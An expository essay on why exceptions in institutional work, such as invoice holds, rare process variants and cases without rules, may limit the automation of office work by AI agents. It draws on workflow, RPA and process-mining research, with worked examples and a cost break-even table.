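# Exceptions as a limit on AI agents in office and institutional work

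## Office automation and the argument from exceptions

Office automation is the use of software to do administrative work, such as paying bills, settling insurance claims or registering new employees. Researchers began building systems for it in the late 1970s, and software now handles much of the routine paperwork in banks, insurers and government agencies. People still handle most of the unusual cases, which specialists call exceptions. An exception is a case, or an event within a case, that the normal procedure does not settle, such as an invoice that arrives without an order number.

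AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own steps, can now attempt some of the work that older office software left to people. Some people argue that agents will get stuck on the same exceptions as older software, while others argue that agents differ from it in the ways that matter for handling exceptions.

### An office that pays invoices

An imaginary accounts department in a mid-sized organization pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Each invoice is a case, meaning one item of work passing through a process. The workflow is the sequence of steps the department follows to handle an invoice.

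GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US federal government's auditor, lists five long-standing steps in an ordinary government purchase: an official authorizes the order, someone receives and accepts the goods, the invoice arrives, officials approve and authorize payment, and the government pays. Traditionally, clerks compared the descriptions, quantities, quality and prices on the order, the receiving report and the invoice. An official who authorized a payment could, under certain circumstances, be personally liable for it.

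Software now does most of the comparing. The rules in Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching*, a help page for the company's accounting software, are short. In a three-way match, the quantity billed must not exceed the quantity ordered or the quantity received, and the price on the invoice must not exceed the price on the order. The office can allow some excess, called a tolerance, on each limit.

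Suppose the office orders 40 chairs at $90 each. The loading dock records 40 chairs, and the supplier bills $3,600 for 40 chairs at $90 each. All the checks pass. The software then sends the invoice to the manager whose budget covers the chairs, the manager approves it with a click, and the payment goes out. Gibby explains in *Resolving Match Exception Invoice Holds in Oracle Fusion* that the match comes before the approval because nobody wants to ask an executive to sign off on a bill that later turns out to be wrong.

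Gibby, a consultant on these systems, also gives an example of an invoice that fails. An office orders 100 desks, and its dock has recorded 80 of them when the supplier's bill arrives for all 100. The software divides the excess by the number received, which gives (100 − 80) / 80, or 25%. If the office tolerates 15%, it would accept a bill for up to 80 × 1.15 = 92 desks. The software therefore puts a hold on the invoice, and the office cannot pay until the hold is removed.

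Somebody now has to find out what happened. A second truck may be due on Thursday, in which case the office should wait. All 100 desks may have come, with 20 going straight upstairs without passing the dock, in which case it should enter the missing receipt. This is common enough that Gibby describes a separate procedure for it. Or the supplier may have run short and billed for the full order anyway, in which case the office should ask for a corrected bill. The three numbers in the system are the same in each case. The office might also pay for the desks it has and hold back the rest, an option that appears in Oracle's *Types of Holds*.

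According to Gibby, settling such a hold can take two to four teams, drawn from the buyers, payables clerks, receiving dock and inspectors. At the University of California, Riverside, a hold over the quantity received goes to the person named as receiver on the original request, while a hold over price goes to the staff who handle the department's transactions, according to the university's *Invoice Holds*. The emails go out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so staff may not hear about an invoice that fails on a Friday night until Monday. If one invoice in twenty failed at the invented office, its staff would have 500 of these small investigations a month.

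### From workflow systems to software robots

The first software to manage such a process from end to end was the workflow management system. The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999), an industry body's attempt to standardize vendors' terms, reserves "workflow" for the automated version of a process. It describes a workflow management system as software that stores a definition of the process, creates a new instance of it for each case, assigns work to the right participants and starts other programs when needed. In the invoice office, this software stores the order of steps (match, approve, pay), puts the chairs invoice on the manager's list, and lets a supervisor reassign the work if the manager is on leave. The people who set it up usually write most of the rules in advance.

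Van der Aalst, La Rosa and Santoro, in *Business Process Management*, trace these systems back to prototypes of the late 1970s, such as Officetalk and SCOOP, and date the commercial boom to about 1995. Vendors of the period took manufacturing as their model and promoted straight-through processing, in which a case runs from start to finish without human involvement, like a car on a fully automated assembly line. The chairs invoice comes close. If the office had waived the manager's approval for small sums, nobody would have handled the invoice, and it would have counted toward the office's straight-through rate, the share of cases completed without human involvement.

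*Robotic Process Automation*, a 2018 editorial by van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, concludes that straight-through processing suits only a few processes. Its lead author also co-wrote the earlier history. The systems were expensive, and people found them rigid because they forced work to fit an idealized version of the process. Few organizations ran their processes on them. The idea did last in the settlement of financial trades, where it began and where cases are highly standardized. The *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* from DTCC, the company at the center of US securities processing, puts the share of trades affirmed (those whose details the customer's side had confirmed) at 85% in April 2024. After the United States shortened its settlement deadline that May, the share affirmed on the day of the trade reached 97% by December. Someone may still have handled an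 affirmed trade manually, so this measures promptness more than true straight-through processing, but it gives an idea of what is possible when cases are uniform.

Much of the expense came from having to rebuild an organization's underlying systems or connect them to each other, which van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl call "inside-out" automation. Their example is a university that hires hundreds of people a year. Each new employee has to be entered in the systems for salaries, pensions, teaching, research projects and finance, which were never designed to exchange data. So staff type the same details several times, serving as the "glue" between programs. The invoice office has the same problem if its dock keeps receipts in one program and its accountants keep invoices in another.

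Robotic process automation, or RPA, leaves all those systems unchanged. It is software that follows a fixed script and operates other programs through their screens, as a person would. A running script is called a bot. A bot in the invoice office might open the dock's program, copy the number of desks received, switch to the accounting program, paste the number into the right field and click "save". Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl call this the "outside-in" approach. It appealed to offices because they could get a bot working quickly, without waiting for the IT department to rebuild anything. But the bot depended on the screen staying the same. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling exceptions in agent systems, a moved button or a renamed field is enough to disrupt a bot.

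Many organizations run both bots and workflow systems. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, examined the websites of 18 leading vendors and found that robotic process automation (RPA) automates individual steps on top of existing systems, whereas workflow automation coordinates the whole process. All 18 sold both attended bots, which an employee starts when needed, and unattended bots, which run on a schedule or when an earlier step triggers them. Roughly 55% offered a recorder that turns an employee's clicks and keystrokes into a script. Vendors still expected people to be involved, and about 80% sold tools to help managers handle approval requests, which exist because business rules cannot make every decision.

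RPA extended automation to work that was repetitive but too infrequent to justify rebuilding a system. Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl classed rarer, irregular cases as work for humans only.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to finish a task. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places the technologies on a spectrum by how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task is left undecided until the work is under way. A bot's developer decides nearly all of it beforehand, while an agent decides much of it during the case.

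A bot whose script has no branch for short deliveries would stop at the desks invoice or pass it to a clerk. An agent could read the delivery note, search the mailbox for a message about a second truck, ask the dock staff whether any desks went upstairs, and propose paying for 80. Agents also do not need to work through the screen. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested simple agents that use a command line and the programming interfaces of business software, and they matched or outperformed more elaborate designs on a range of office-system tasks.

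In practice the categories overlap. Most of the corporate deployments behind the *Capability Framework* were workflows with a fixed order of steps, some of which a model handled. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA and workflow products now include ready-made blocks that call an agent to draft a reply to a customer, summarize a message or route it to the right person. An office that "uses agents" today may well have one or two of them within a process that a workflow engineer from 1995 would recognize.

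An agent's freedom also has drawbacks on routine work. For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a scripted bot and an agent to fetch mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a Brazilian laboratory's web portal. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The bot made the right decision on 98.90% of the exams and the agent on 96.49%. The bot took about 16 seconds per patient and cost about 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model from 2025, so a current model would probably be more accurate. However, the conditions favored the bot, because the portal hardly changed during the test and the developers had worked out its oddities before either program ran. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how either would handle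 a case that nobody had planned for.

### The argument in five steps

The argument from exceptions projects this history onto AI agents. It has five premises, and the last is also its conclusion.

1. Institutional work has a long tail of exceptions: many kinds of case that each occur rarely but together make up a substantial share of the work.
2. Automating a rare kind of case costs more than it saves.
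3. Earlier automation therefore left the tail to people.
4. AI agents face the same tail and are unreliable on it.
5. People must therefore stay in the process, and the takeover of such work by agents will be slow.

Invoice processing offers many examples of the opening premise. Gibby describes suppliers who sell a swab kit as one item but also list the specimen cup and the cotton swab on the bill, at $0 each. The software counts three items against an order for one and holds the invoice, although the price is correct. Someone could write a rule for this, but they would have to notice the pattern, test the rule against all the invoices that merely look similar, and update it when the supplier changes its paperwork. For a supplier that bills twice a year, using a clerk is cheaper. The same judgment, repeated across hundreds of oddities, leads to the division of labor in premise 3, with software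 handling the common cases and people handling the rest.

This history is about scripts and fixed rules, so it bears on agents only if they share the same weakness. Premise 4 is that they do. People who accept it tend to worry less about an agent that stops than about one that carries on. A held invoice is at least visible, but an agent that wrongly decides the 20 missing desks are upstairs, and pays, leaves a record that looks like a success. In linked business systems, such an error can spread through later records and approvals. The conclusion also combines two claims, that some people must remain and that the change will be slow. The first could be true without the second, since an office might keep two clerks for the hardest invoices and still hand over the rest within a year.

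Proponents of the rival view accept that rare cases come in many kinds and that older software left them to people, but they dispute premises 2 and 4. The claim that rare cases cost more to automate than they save assumes that each kind needs its own script. An agent works from general instructions and the documents that come with the case, so the swab kit and the missing desks might need no separate development, only the expense of running the agent a little longer.

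The rival view treats reliability on unusual cases as a matter of degree. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026), a study of IT operations in financial services, rejects the RPA practice of sorting tasks into those a machine can do and those it cannot. Agents can attempt tasks in the second group, with success rates that vary by task. An office that took this view would judge exceptions by kind rather than all together, deciding which an agent may settle alone, which it may only prepare for a clerk, and which it should leave untouched.

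## What counts as an exception

An office that wants to judge exceptions by kind has to agree on what they are. An exception is a case that the normal procedure does not settle, so what counts as one depends on the procedure. The bill for the missing desks is an exception in an office that tolerates an excess of 15%, but an office that tolerated 25% would pay it without review.

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, define exceptions differently, as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. If an agent phoned the dock and sorted out the desks by itself, the case would not be an exception under their definition, but under the procedural definition the agent would have handled one. The procedural definition is better suited to asking whether agents can take over this work, because Strong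 and Miller's excludes any case an agent can handle without help.

### Errors, variants, edge cases and workarounds

Many exceptions start with an error, such as a supplier typing the wrong price. Strong and Miller point out that others involve no error, as when a customer asks for faster delivery. Errors can also occur without an exception. If a supplier delivers 80 desks and bills for 88, and the software accepts the 10% excess, the office pays for eight desks it never received. This is a silent error, a wrong result that the automation records as a success without alerting anyone.

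A process variant is a distinct sequence of steps that at least one case has followed. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, describes a corporate accounting office where some orders arrived and were billed in installments. Staff paid for what had come, noted the payment in the margin of the order, and returned the order to a temporary file until the next delivery. These orders followed a different variant from the rest, but they were not exceptions because the office had a routine for them. Rarity does not make a variant an exception either. Van der Aalst points out in *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* that infrequent behavior is not automatically undesirable and that undesirable behavior may be frequent.

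An edge case lies at the limit of what a rule covers, like a bill for exactly 92 desks under the 15% tolerance. A careful programmer would test it, but the rule still determines the outcome.

A workaround is a way to get past a system that does not fit people's work. Strong and Miller cite engineers who learned to enter "incorrect" parameters to make a program produce correct results. Workarounds can hide exceptions from anyone who later counts them. For example, if a clerk enters a receipt for 20 desks nobody has seen so that an invoice goes through before a deadline, the case will look ordinary in the records.

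### Business exceptions and system exceptions

RPA tools classify exceptions by cause, mainly to decide whether the bot should try again. *Business Exception vs Application Exception*, a help page from UiPath, one of the leading RPA vendors, gives the example of a bot that copies employees' phone numbers from a database into a financial program. If the program freezes, the bot cannot find the field it needs. Exceptions like this, caused by the software, are generally called system exceptions, though UiPath calls this one an application exception and Microsoft would call it an IT exception. If the phone number is incomplete, the program rejects it. This is a business exception, which is caused by the content of the case.

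An office can set UiPath's software to retry application exceptions automatically. By default the software does not retry business exceptions, because the number would still be incomplete, and UiPath suggests notifying a person instead. Microsoft's *Manage work queues*, the equivalent page for its automation product, adds a "generic" exception for unexpected errors that fit neither category.

This division helps send a problem to the right department, but it is a poor guide to how hard the problem will be, since a missing digit and a disputed insurance claim are both business exceptions.

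Agents also introduce failures that do not fit the two categories well. *SHIELDA* lists 36 types of exception, including outdated memory, invented facts and stopping too early, across 12 components of agent systems. In one example, a user complains to a music-tutoring agent that "this is too slow", which could mean the playback, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a segment. A frozen program is usually obvious, but an agent that guesses the wrong meaning can carry on and produce a sensible plan for something the user did not want.

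### Expected and unexpected exceptions

Workflow researchers in the 1990s focused more on whether a designer could have foreseen the exception. *Workflow Recovery* (Eder and Liebhart, 1996) separates basic failures, such as a network going down, from failures in the programs that carry out individual steps, and divides the remaining exceptions into expected and unexpected ones. *Workflow Recovery Framework for Exception Handling* (Mourão and Antunes) illustrates the expected kind with a car rental company. The company cannot know which customer will crash, but it knows some will, so it can plan how to reschedule the damaged car's later bookings. An unexpected exception might be a change in the rules, or in the way the company handles an important client's orders.

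Mourão and Antunes (2005) replaced the two classes with a continuum in *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*. They also noted that designers deliberately leave out some predictable exceptions to keep the process model simple. The software may therefore have no rule for an exception that staff know well. For example, any clerk who had paid the swab-kit supplier twice before would expect the extra lines at $0.

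Designers can write instructions only for exceptions they expect. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) sets out the possible instructions for five kinds of event: a step fails, a deadline passes, a person or a piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the case violates a constraint such as a credit limit. For each event, the designer makes three decisions.

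- What happens to the step itself? There are 15 options, which depend on how far the step has got. If an employee has already started it, the software can let them continue, make them restart, give the step to a particular colleague, offer it to a group again, or mark it as failed or as complete.
- What happens to the rest of the case? The software can carry on, cancel the case's remaining steps, or cancel steps in every case of the same process.
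- What does the software do about the damage? It can do nothing, undo the work, or compensate for it in some other way.

That gives 15 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, though many make no sense for a given event. In the paper's example, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for picking an order. The software reassigns the task and checks whether the order can still leave within 48 hours. If it cannot, the customer gets a small credit, and the new worker then starts picking. If the credit check fails to run, an order needing less than $100 of credit goes ahead anyway, but the software restarts the check for larger sums.

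Russell and colleagues compared this catalogue with eight commercial workflow systems and process languages. Support was widespread only for handling missed deadlines, and none of the eight could handle an unavailable person or piece of data. The catalogue also assumes that software detects each exception immediately and knows its type, which is reasonable for a missed deadline but not for eight desks that never arrived.

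### How staff settled exceptions

Suchman, then a researcher at Xerox, wanted to know what a "procedure" meant to the people who carried it out. In the summer of 1979 she taped staff in the accounting office as they worked and analyzed one episode in detail. The official procedure was a paper version of the three-way match. In that episode, a supplier sent a past-due invoice for two items from an order of eight. The original order was missing from the files. The receiving report showed all eight items as delivered, but the paid invoices covered only two of the other six, which left four items neither billed nor paid for. Yet the supplier said the past-due invoice was the last one.

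The clerk and her supervisor went through the files together. Eventually the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only page two, and page one was missing. The tax on it was $117, too much for the goods on that page. The missing page must therefore have billed the four other items, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told her to ask the supplier for page one and offer to pay the past-due invoice in return.

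Suchman argued that the "smooth flow" of a procedure is a result staff work toward, not the work itself. The written steps required the clerk to match the documents but did not cover mismatches. When the documents did not match, the clerk had to find out what had happened before she could produce a file that looked as though everyone had followed the steps. Suchman did not consider this faking, because the purpose of the procedure was to produce an orderly file.

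She also concluded that full automation of such work was "neither possible nor desirable". One episode is weak evidence for that, and she described the study as suggestive. The episode does show that a routine payment took investigative work, but most of that work was reading documents, comparing them and noticing an odd tax figure. A current agent with access to the files could plausibly do the same, up to the point where somebody had to get page one from the supplier.

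Strong and Miller studied a much larger process at a Fortune 100 manufacturer of electronic systems, which handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with roughly 250 pieces of information. The company intended its software to prepare orders for the factory with little help, but employed 100 people to check and correct them. The researchers interviewed experts, observed the process for eight working days and reviewed archival records. They found eight major types of exception, and every order needed some manual intervention.

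That last finding depends partly on their definition. The software gave each order a month, and an employee then had to choose the week. Since somebody did this for every order, it was arguably a normal step that the company had left to people. Other exceptions are harder to describe as normal steps. In 25–50% of orders the software assigned parts to the wrong plant, because the company had reorganized its plants and had not yet rewritten the programs. Employees scanned every line of every order to catch this. Even so, about 8,000 orders a year left the process with an uncaught exception. Most were found in the factory, but some reached customers as late deliveries or products that did not work.

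Strong and Miller thought the company could get rid of many exceptions by updating its programs. They were less hopeful about exceptions that arose because departments wanted different things. Salespeople had revenue targets, so they submitted "soft" orders, which named the right product but lacked some of the options. Company policy allowed only complete orders, but the factory also sometimes had reasons to start on incomplete ones, such as when it had no backlog. Customers could not officially change an order within 30 days of delivery, but the company could hardly enforce this because customers could refuse to accept the goods. Management had built these policies into the software, which mainly meant that employees took longer to get around them. The evidence comes from one company in the early 1990s, although the conflict between sales and production had little to do with the software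 of the time.

### Information, skill and authority

An exception can be hard to settle because somebody lacks information, skill or authority. Information means the facts of the case and the rules that apply to it. Skill is the ability to work out the right answer from that information. Authority is the right to settle the case on the organization's behalf, including in ways the rules do not allow. Somebody can have one of these without the others.

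Suppose a plumber clears a drain, returns the same week when it blocks again, and bills the invoice office $300 for each visit. The software holds the second bill as a duplicate because it lists the same repair at the same address. Nobody has made an error, but the normal procedure cannot settle the case, so it is an exception. The office needs to know whether the plumber made a second visit. An agent that checks for a maintenance ticket can release the payment if one records the visit, but if the only evidence is the caretaker's memory, somebody has to ask the caretaker.

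Strong and Miller saw the same problem when a part did not fit the product a customer had ordered. The part might be a deliberate spare, an ordering mistake or the result of a software fault. The technician called the order processor, who might call the salesperson, who might have to contact the customer. An agent could send those messages faster, but it could not deduce what the customer had meant. Access to information also explained much of the gap between experienced and new employees. Experts processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, who spent longer searching for answers and often had to ask colleagues for knowledge that nobody had written down.

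Suppose a benefits office accepts claims within 30 days of an injury. One arrives on day 41, with a letter confirming that the claimant spent the first 25 days in hospital. The office has all the facts. If its regulations excuse late claims for good cause, an official has to judge whether 25 days in hospital excuse a claim that came 16 days after discharge. The official needs both the skill to make that judgment and the office's permission to make it. If the regulations contain no such provision, the claim fails, however skilled the official is, unless someone with the power to waive the deadline does so. Researchers have tested whether language models would grant such exceptions, but a model's tendency to grant them does not give it the right to do so, and some laws require a person to make the decision.

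A taxonomy that Mourão and Antunes summarize distinguishes rules that exist but that staff cannot find, rules that only partly fit the case, and cases for which the organization has no rule. Searching can solve the first problem, but where there is no rule, someone needs the authority to make one.

The last example is a rule that everyone breaks by agreement. At the company Strong and Miller studied, the official policy was to fill orders first come, first served. But salespeople phoned to ask for priority, and the order processors decided partly from an undocumented list of important customers, which they knew from experience. Whether these orders were exceptions depends on whether the normal procedure means the official policy or what people did every day. For automation, the official policy is the better choice because the software follows it. By that definition the orders were exceptions,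 even though employees dealt with them all the time.

An agent given only the official policy would refuse every request for priority. An agent that learned from past orders might work out which customers were on the list and treat the favoritism as company policy. Either way, no manager would have decided what the agent should do. The company made some of its informal practice official by capping priority orders at 10% of the total and adding a code for soft orders, which let the factory recognize them without relying on anyone's private knowledge.

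Better reasoning therefore makes an agent more skilled and helps it use recorded information or infer what is missing, as the clerk inferred the contents of page one from the tax. It cannot supply facts that are neither recorded nor possible to infer, or the right to depart from a rule. Organizations can, however, give software that right in advance, and they have done so for decades. The 15% tolerance on invoices is an example, and so is the rule that lets an order go ahead when a credit check for less than $100 fails to run. Where the law allows it, a benefits office could let an agent excuse any claim that is up to 30 days late and comes with a hospital letter. A manager would have to approve that rule and answer for the claims the agent wrongly excused.

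## How long the tail is

The argument from exceptions assumes that institutional work has a long tail, meaning many kinds of rare case that together make up a substantial share of the work. If an office had hundreds of rare kinds of case but they made up only 1% of its work, a clerk or two could handle them, and they would hardly limit automation.

### Event logs and process variants

Estimates of both come from process mining, a field that reconstructs how an organization works from the records in its software. It starts with an event log, in which each line gives at least a case, an activity and a time. Van der Aalst shows part of a log from a purchasing process. Five lines, dated 27 to 30 April 2020, record staff creating order QR5753, sending it, receiving the goods, receiving the invoice and paying.

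To find an order's process variant, an analyst sorts its lines in the event log by time and keeps only the activity names. An order whose invoice arrives before the goods belongs to a different variant from one whose goods arrive first, even if the office pays the same amount on the same day.

A bar chart of the variants, ranked from most to least common, has a few tall bars on the left and a long, low stretch on the right. Van der Aalst writes that 20% of the variants often account for 80% of the cases, a pattern known as the Pareto principle.

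Van der Aalst divides the curve into three zones, with traditional automation on the left, RPA in the middle and people on the right. He thinks it is "pointless" to try to automate the variants on the right because of the cost, because there are too few examples to learn from, and because people may rely on information that nobody recorded.

### Six processes compared

The 80/20 pattern is a rule of thumb, and real processes depart from it in both directions. Tama, Comuzzi and Ko (2020), in *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes*, used six public event logs to test methods for predicting the next step in a case. For each log, they counted the variants and how many of the most common ones were needed to cover 80% of the cases. The last column of the table is estimated from their counts, using a method explained below.

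| Process | Cases | Steps per case | Variants | Variants covering 80% of cases | Chance that the next case follows a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines, Italian city | 10,000 | 3.5 | 44 | 2 | under 0.5% |
| Hospital billing | 10,000 | 5.0 | 288 | 3 | under 3% |
| Helpdesk tickets, Italian software company | 3,804 | 3.6 | 154 | 5 | under 4% |
| IT incidents, car manufacturer | 7,554 | 8.7 | 2,278 | 767 | 20–30% |
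| Loan applications, financial institution | 13,087 | 20.0 | 4,366 | 1,748 | 20–33% |
| Sepsis patients, hospital | 1,050 | 14.5 | 846 | 635 | 61–80% |

None of the six is close to 80/20. Covering 80% of the cases takes 5% of the variants for traffic fines, 40% for the loan process and 75% for the sepsis log.

In the loan log, the 1,748 most common variants cover 80% of the cases. The other 2,618 variants share the remaining 20%, or about 2,617 cases. Every variant has at least one case, so each application in this last fifth took a path that no other application took. The same is true of the IT incidents (1,511 variants for about 1,511 cases) and the sepsis patients (211 variants for about 210).

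Part of the explanation is that some cases are longer. If ten steps in a process can each go one of two ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. A loan application has 20 steps on average, while a traffic fine has three or four.

The 10,000 traffic fines are an extract from a larger log of 150,370 cases and 231 variants. *Navigating Process Mining* (Kovács and Jlidi, 2024) analyzes the full log. The most common path, which 56,482 cases (38%) followed, has five steps and appears to end in credit collection, so the police have a routine for drivers who do not pay. Only 134 cases, fewer than one in a thousand, end with an appeal to a judge. Many variants are rare, but together they account for a very small share of the cases.

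### The chance that the next case is new

An office that is considering automation cares about next month's cases, and some of those will follow paths that are not in its log. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next insect in the trap is to belong to a species they have not yet caught. Alan Turing worked out an answer while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

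chance that the next case is new ≈ number of one-off variants ÷ number of cases

If we remove a random case from the log, its path is missing from the remaining cases only when that case was a one-off, so the chance of this happening is the share of cases that are one-offs. Removing one case from thousands hardly changes the log, so the same share is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next case will follow a new path. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to event logs, with a correction that is negligible for logs of this size.

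The loan log has at least 2,618 one-off variants, equal to 20% of its 13,087 cases. The share could be higher because some of the other 1,748 variants may also have only one case, but it cannot exceed 33%, the result if practically all 4,366 variants were one-offs. By this formula, between a fifth and a third of new loan applications would take a path that none of the previous 13,087 had taken.

The sepsis log allows a tighter estimate. Let *x* be the number of one-off variants. The other 846 − *x* variants have at least two cases each, and there are 1,050 cases in total, so

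*x* + 2(846 − *x*) ≤ 1,050, which gives *x* ≥ 642.

Dividing 642 by 1,050 gives 61%. The next sepsis patient will more likely than not follow a path the hospital has never recorded.

At most 42 of the 10,000 traffic fines in the extract can be one-offs, so the chance that the next fine is of a new kind is about 0.4% or less. The extract contains only 44 of the 231 variants, or kinds of case, in the full log, but the missing kinds would account for fewer than one fine in 200. Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *SpeciAL4PM*, call the share of existing kinds that a log contains its completeness, and the share of all cases that belong to those kinds its coverage. The extract has low completeness but very high coverage, and coverage matters more for automation.

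The estimate assumes that each path has a fixed probability and that cases are independent. If the lender changes its procedure, the estimate from the old log understates the chance of a new path. If a clerk or program records a step incorrectly, the log can gain a one-off variant that never happened, which raises the estimate.

### Differences that do not matter

A more basic objection is that any difference in the recorded sequence, however trivial, creates a new variant. In *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, Fasolino (2026) found 884 variants among 1,754 stays. The most common covered only 4.3% of stays. In that variant, the patient enters, goes through triage, has one check of vital signs and leaves. The second most common variant is the same but with two checks, and the seventh has three. No nurse would consider a patient with three checks a new kind of case.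 Merging these three variants produces one that covers 9.4% of stays.

In some logs, nearly every case follows its own path. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) includes statistics for building-permit logs from five Dutch municipalities, one log from each. One of them has 753 cases and 752 variants, so 751 applications followed a path that no other did, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next application follows a new path is 99.7%. But that log distinguishes 396 types of event, so even two ordinary applications would rarely match, and a new path doesn't necessarily mean that officials faced an unprecedented case.

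Van der Aalst illustrates the remedy with a log of 14,992 cases, all of them unique. When he removes the rare activities, only 20 variants remain, and four of them cover 80% of the cases. The numbers look invented, because the frequencies of the largest variants fall by exactly a third from one to the next. His smaller example shows how the method works. Of 100 cases, 65 follow the steps *a, b, c, d*, and 25 follow *a, c, b, d*. The other ten follow *a, b, c, d* with one of five extra steps added, each of which occurs twice, so there are seven variants in all. Deleting every step that occurs fewer than ten times turns those ten cases into *a, b, c, d*, which leaves two variants with 75 and 25 cases.

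This kind of simplification removes much more variety from some real logs than from others. Wangelik, Rafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models*, used a reduced version of the loan log with the same 13,087 cases. It has 10 types of activity and 17 variants, compared with 36 types of event and 4,366 variants in the version Tama and colleagues used. This lowers the chance that the next application follows a new path from at least one in five to about one in a thousand, so most of the variety in the loan log comes from detail that the reduced version omits. Their version of the incident log also has fewer types of step, 4 instead of 13, but the number of variants only falls from 2,278 to 1,511.

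### What the objection means for agents

The length of the tail therefore depends on how much variation the handler can ignore. A bot with a fixed script can ignore very little. It needs a prewritten branch for a step that comes early or happens twice, so the raw number of variants is a fair measure of the difficulty for a bot. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it might have no trouble with a new path made up of familiar steps.

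The individual steps are nearly always familiar. The sepsis log has 15,214 events but only 16 types of activity, so by the Good-Turing formula the chance that the next event is a type the hospital has never recorded is at most about 0.1%. But the chance that the next patient's whole sequence of steps is new is at least 61%.

Tama and colleagues' experiment suggests that the order of the steps is also fairly regular. Their classifiers, simple by current standards, predicted the next event from the types of the previous three to five events and the time those events had taken. The best were right about 85% of the time on the traffic, billing and helpdesk logs and about 65% on the other three. Predicting the next step correctly two times out of three, in a process where most or many paths are unique, means the process still contains a lot of routine. Predicting what staff did next is easier,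 though, than knowing what they should have done.

But this does not mean the tail has only 17 loan variants, or 20 in van der Aalst's illustration. His method deletes whatever is rare in order to separate usual from unusual behavior. Suppose one of the five extra steps in his small example is a fraud investigation. After the analyst deletes it, the case looks like the 65 ordinary ones, but someone still had to investigate the fraud. The reduced loan log has 60,849 events, against 262,200 in the one Tama and colleagues used, and the missing events were also part of the process. Fasolino removed 11 stays of more than 48 hours before counting the variants because they belonged to what he called "an exceptional regime". That makes sense for studying normal patient flow, but not for counting exceptions.

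Variants can also make cases look more alike than they are. The invoice for the missing desks might follow the same path, from hold to release to payment, whether the desks were on a second truck or already upstairs. A late benefits claim with a hospital letter could go through the same steps as one with a flimsy excuse. Van der Aalst points out that including other information, such as customers, costs and the text of forms, would make every case unique. A count of variants is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of decisions that need separate thought. To get a better count, an office would have to sample one-off cases and ask experienced staff which had needed a different decision.

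It is also unclear from Fasolino's log what the emergency department's normal procedure is. He argues that the hospital has no standard path from which a patient could deviate. Exceptions are defined by the normal procedure, so without one, either every case is an exception or none is. An agent would have no rule to follow even in ordinary cases, which is a harder problem than a long tail.

### How much work is in the tail

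These figures all count cases, but the premise is about work, and a rare case may take much longer than a common one. Van der Aalst writes in *Process Mining and RPA* that the 20% of cases outside the mainstream consume 80% of an organization's resources. He gives no data for this, so it should count as an informed guess. The emergency department log offers a little evidence for the same pattern. Average stays on its ten most common paths range from 2.7 to 6.2 hours, while the average for all patients is 6.6 hours, so patients on the rarer paths must have stayed longer on average. But a stay includes a lot of waiting, and the log doesn't record how much time staff spent.

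Companies' own processes also seem to have long tails. Imgrund, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Managing the Long Tail of Business Processes*, applied the idea to whole processes. A company's process experts concentrate on the few most valuable processes and leave a large potential for improvement untouched in the many others. Fischer, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition of the Long Tail of Business Processes*, then used process mining in several companies to test whether variants within processes are distributed the same way. They scored the variants on a set of indicators and found a long tail in every company on every indicator, including the overall potential for improvement.

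They also found that variants in the tail involved fewer customer contacts and more stakeholders. They concluded that the people who do the work should improve these variants themselves, a little at a time, instead of waiting for a central team.

One plausible reason rare cases are expensive is that they involve more stakeholders. Each person has to find time to read the file and reply, and a single invoice hold may take two to four teams to settle. An agent with access to every department's records could save much of that effort if the departments are only passing information along. It would save less if they disagree, as sales and production did over incomplete orders at the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied.

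## Why automation stops partway down the tail

Offices have mostly automated common cases before rare ones, even though automating rare cases would seem to bring the larger gain if they take the most staff time. The reason is premise 2 of the argument from exceptions, that automating a rare kind of case costs more than it saves. A simple calculation shows when that is true for a bot and why it may not be true for an agent.

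### The break-even rule

Automating one kind of case pays for itself when

months in use × (cases per month × saving per case − monthly upkeep) > build cost

The saving per case is the cost of the clerk's time minus the cost of running the automation and checking its work. The office's monthly fixed cost is the build cost divided by the months in use, plus monthly upkeep. Dividing that fixed cost by the saving per case gives the number of cases a month at which the office breaks even. The inputs below are illustrative.

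| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost | $5,000 | $200 |
| Monthly upkeep | $100 | $10 |
| Saving per case | $3 | $1.50 |
| Months in use | 24 | 24 |
| Cases per month needed to break even | about 103 | about 13 |

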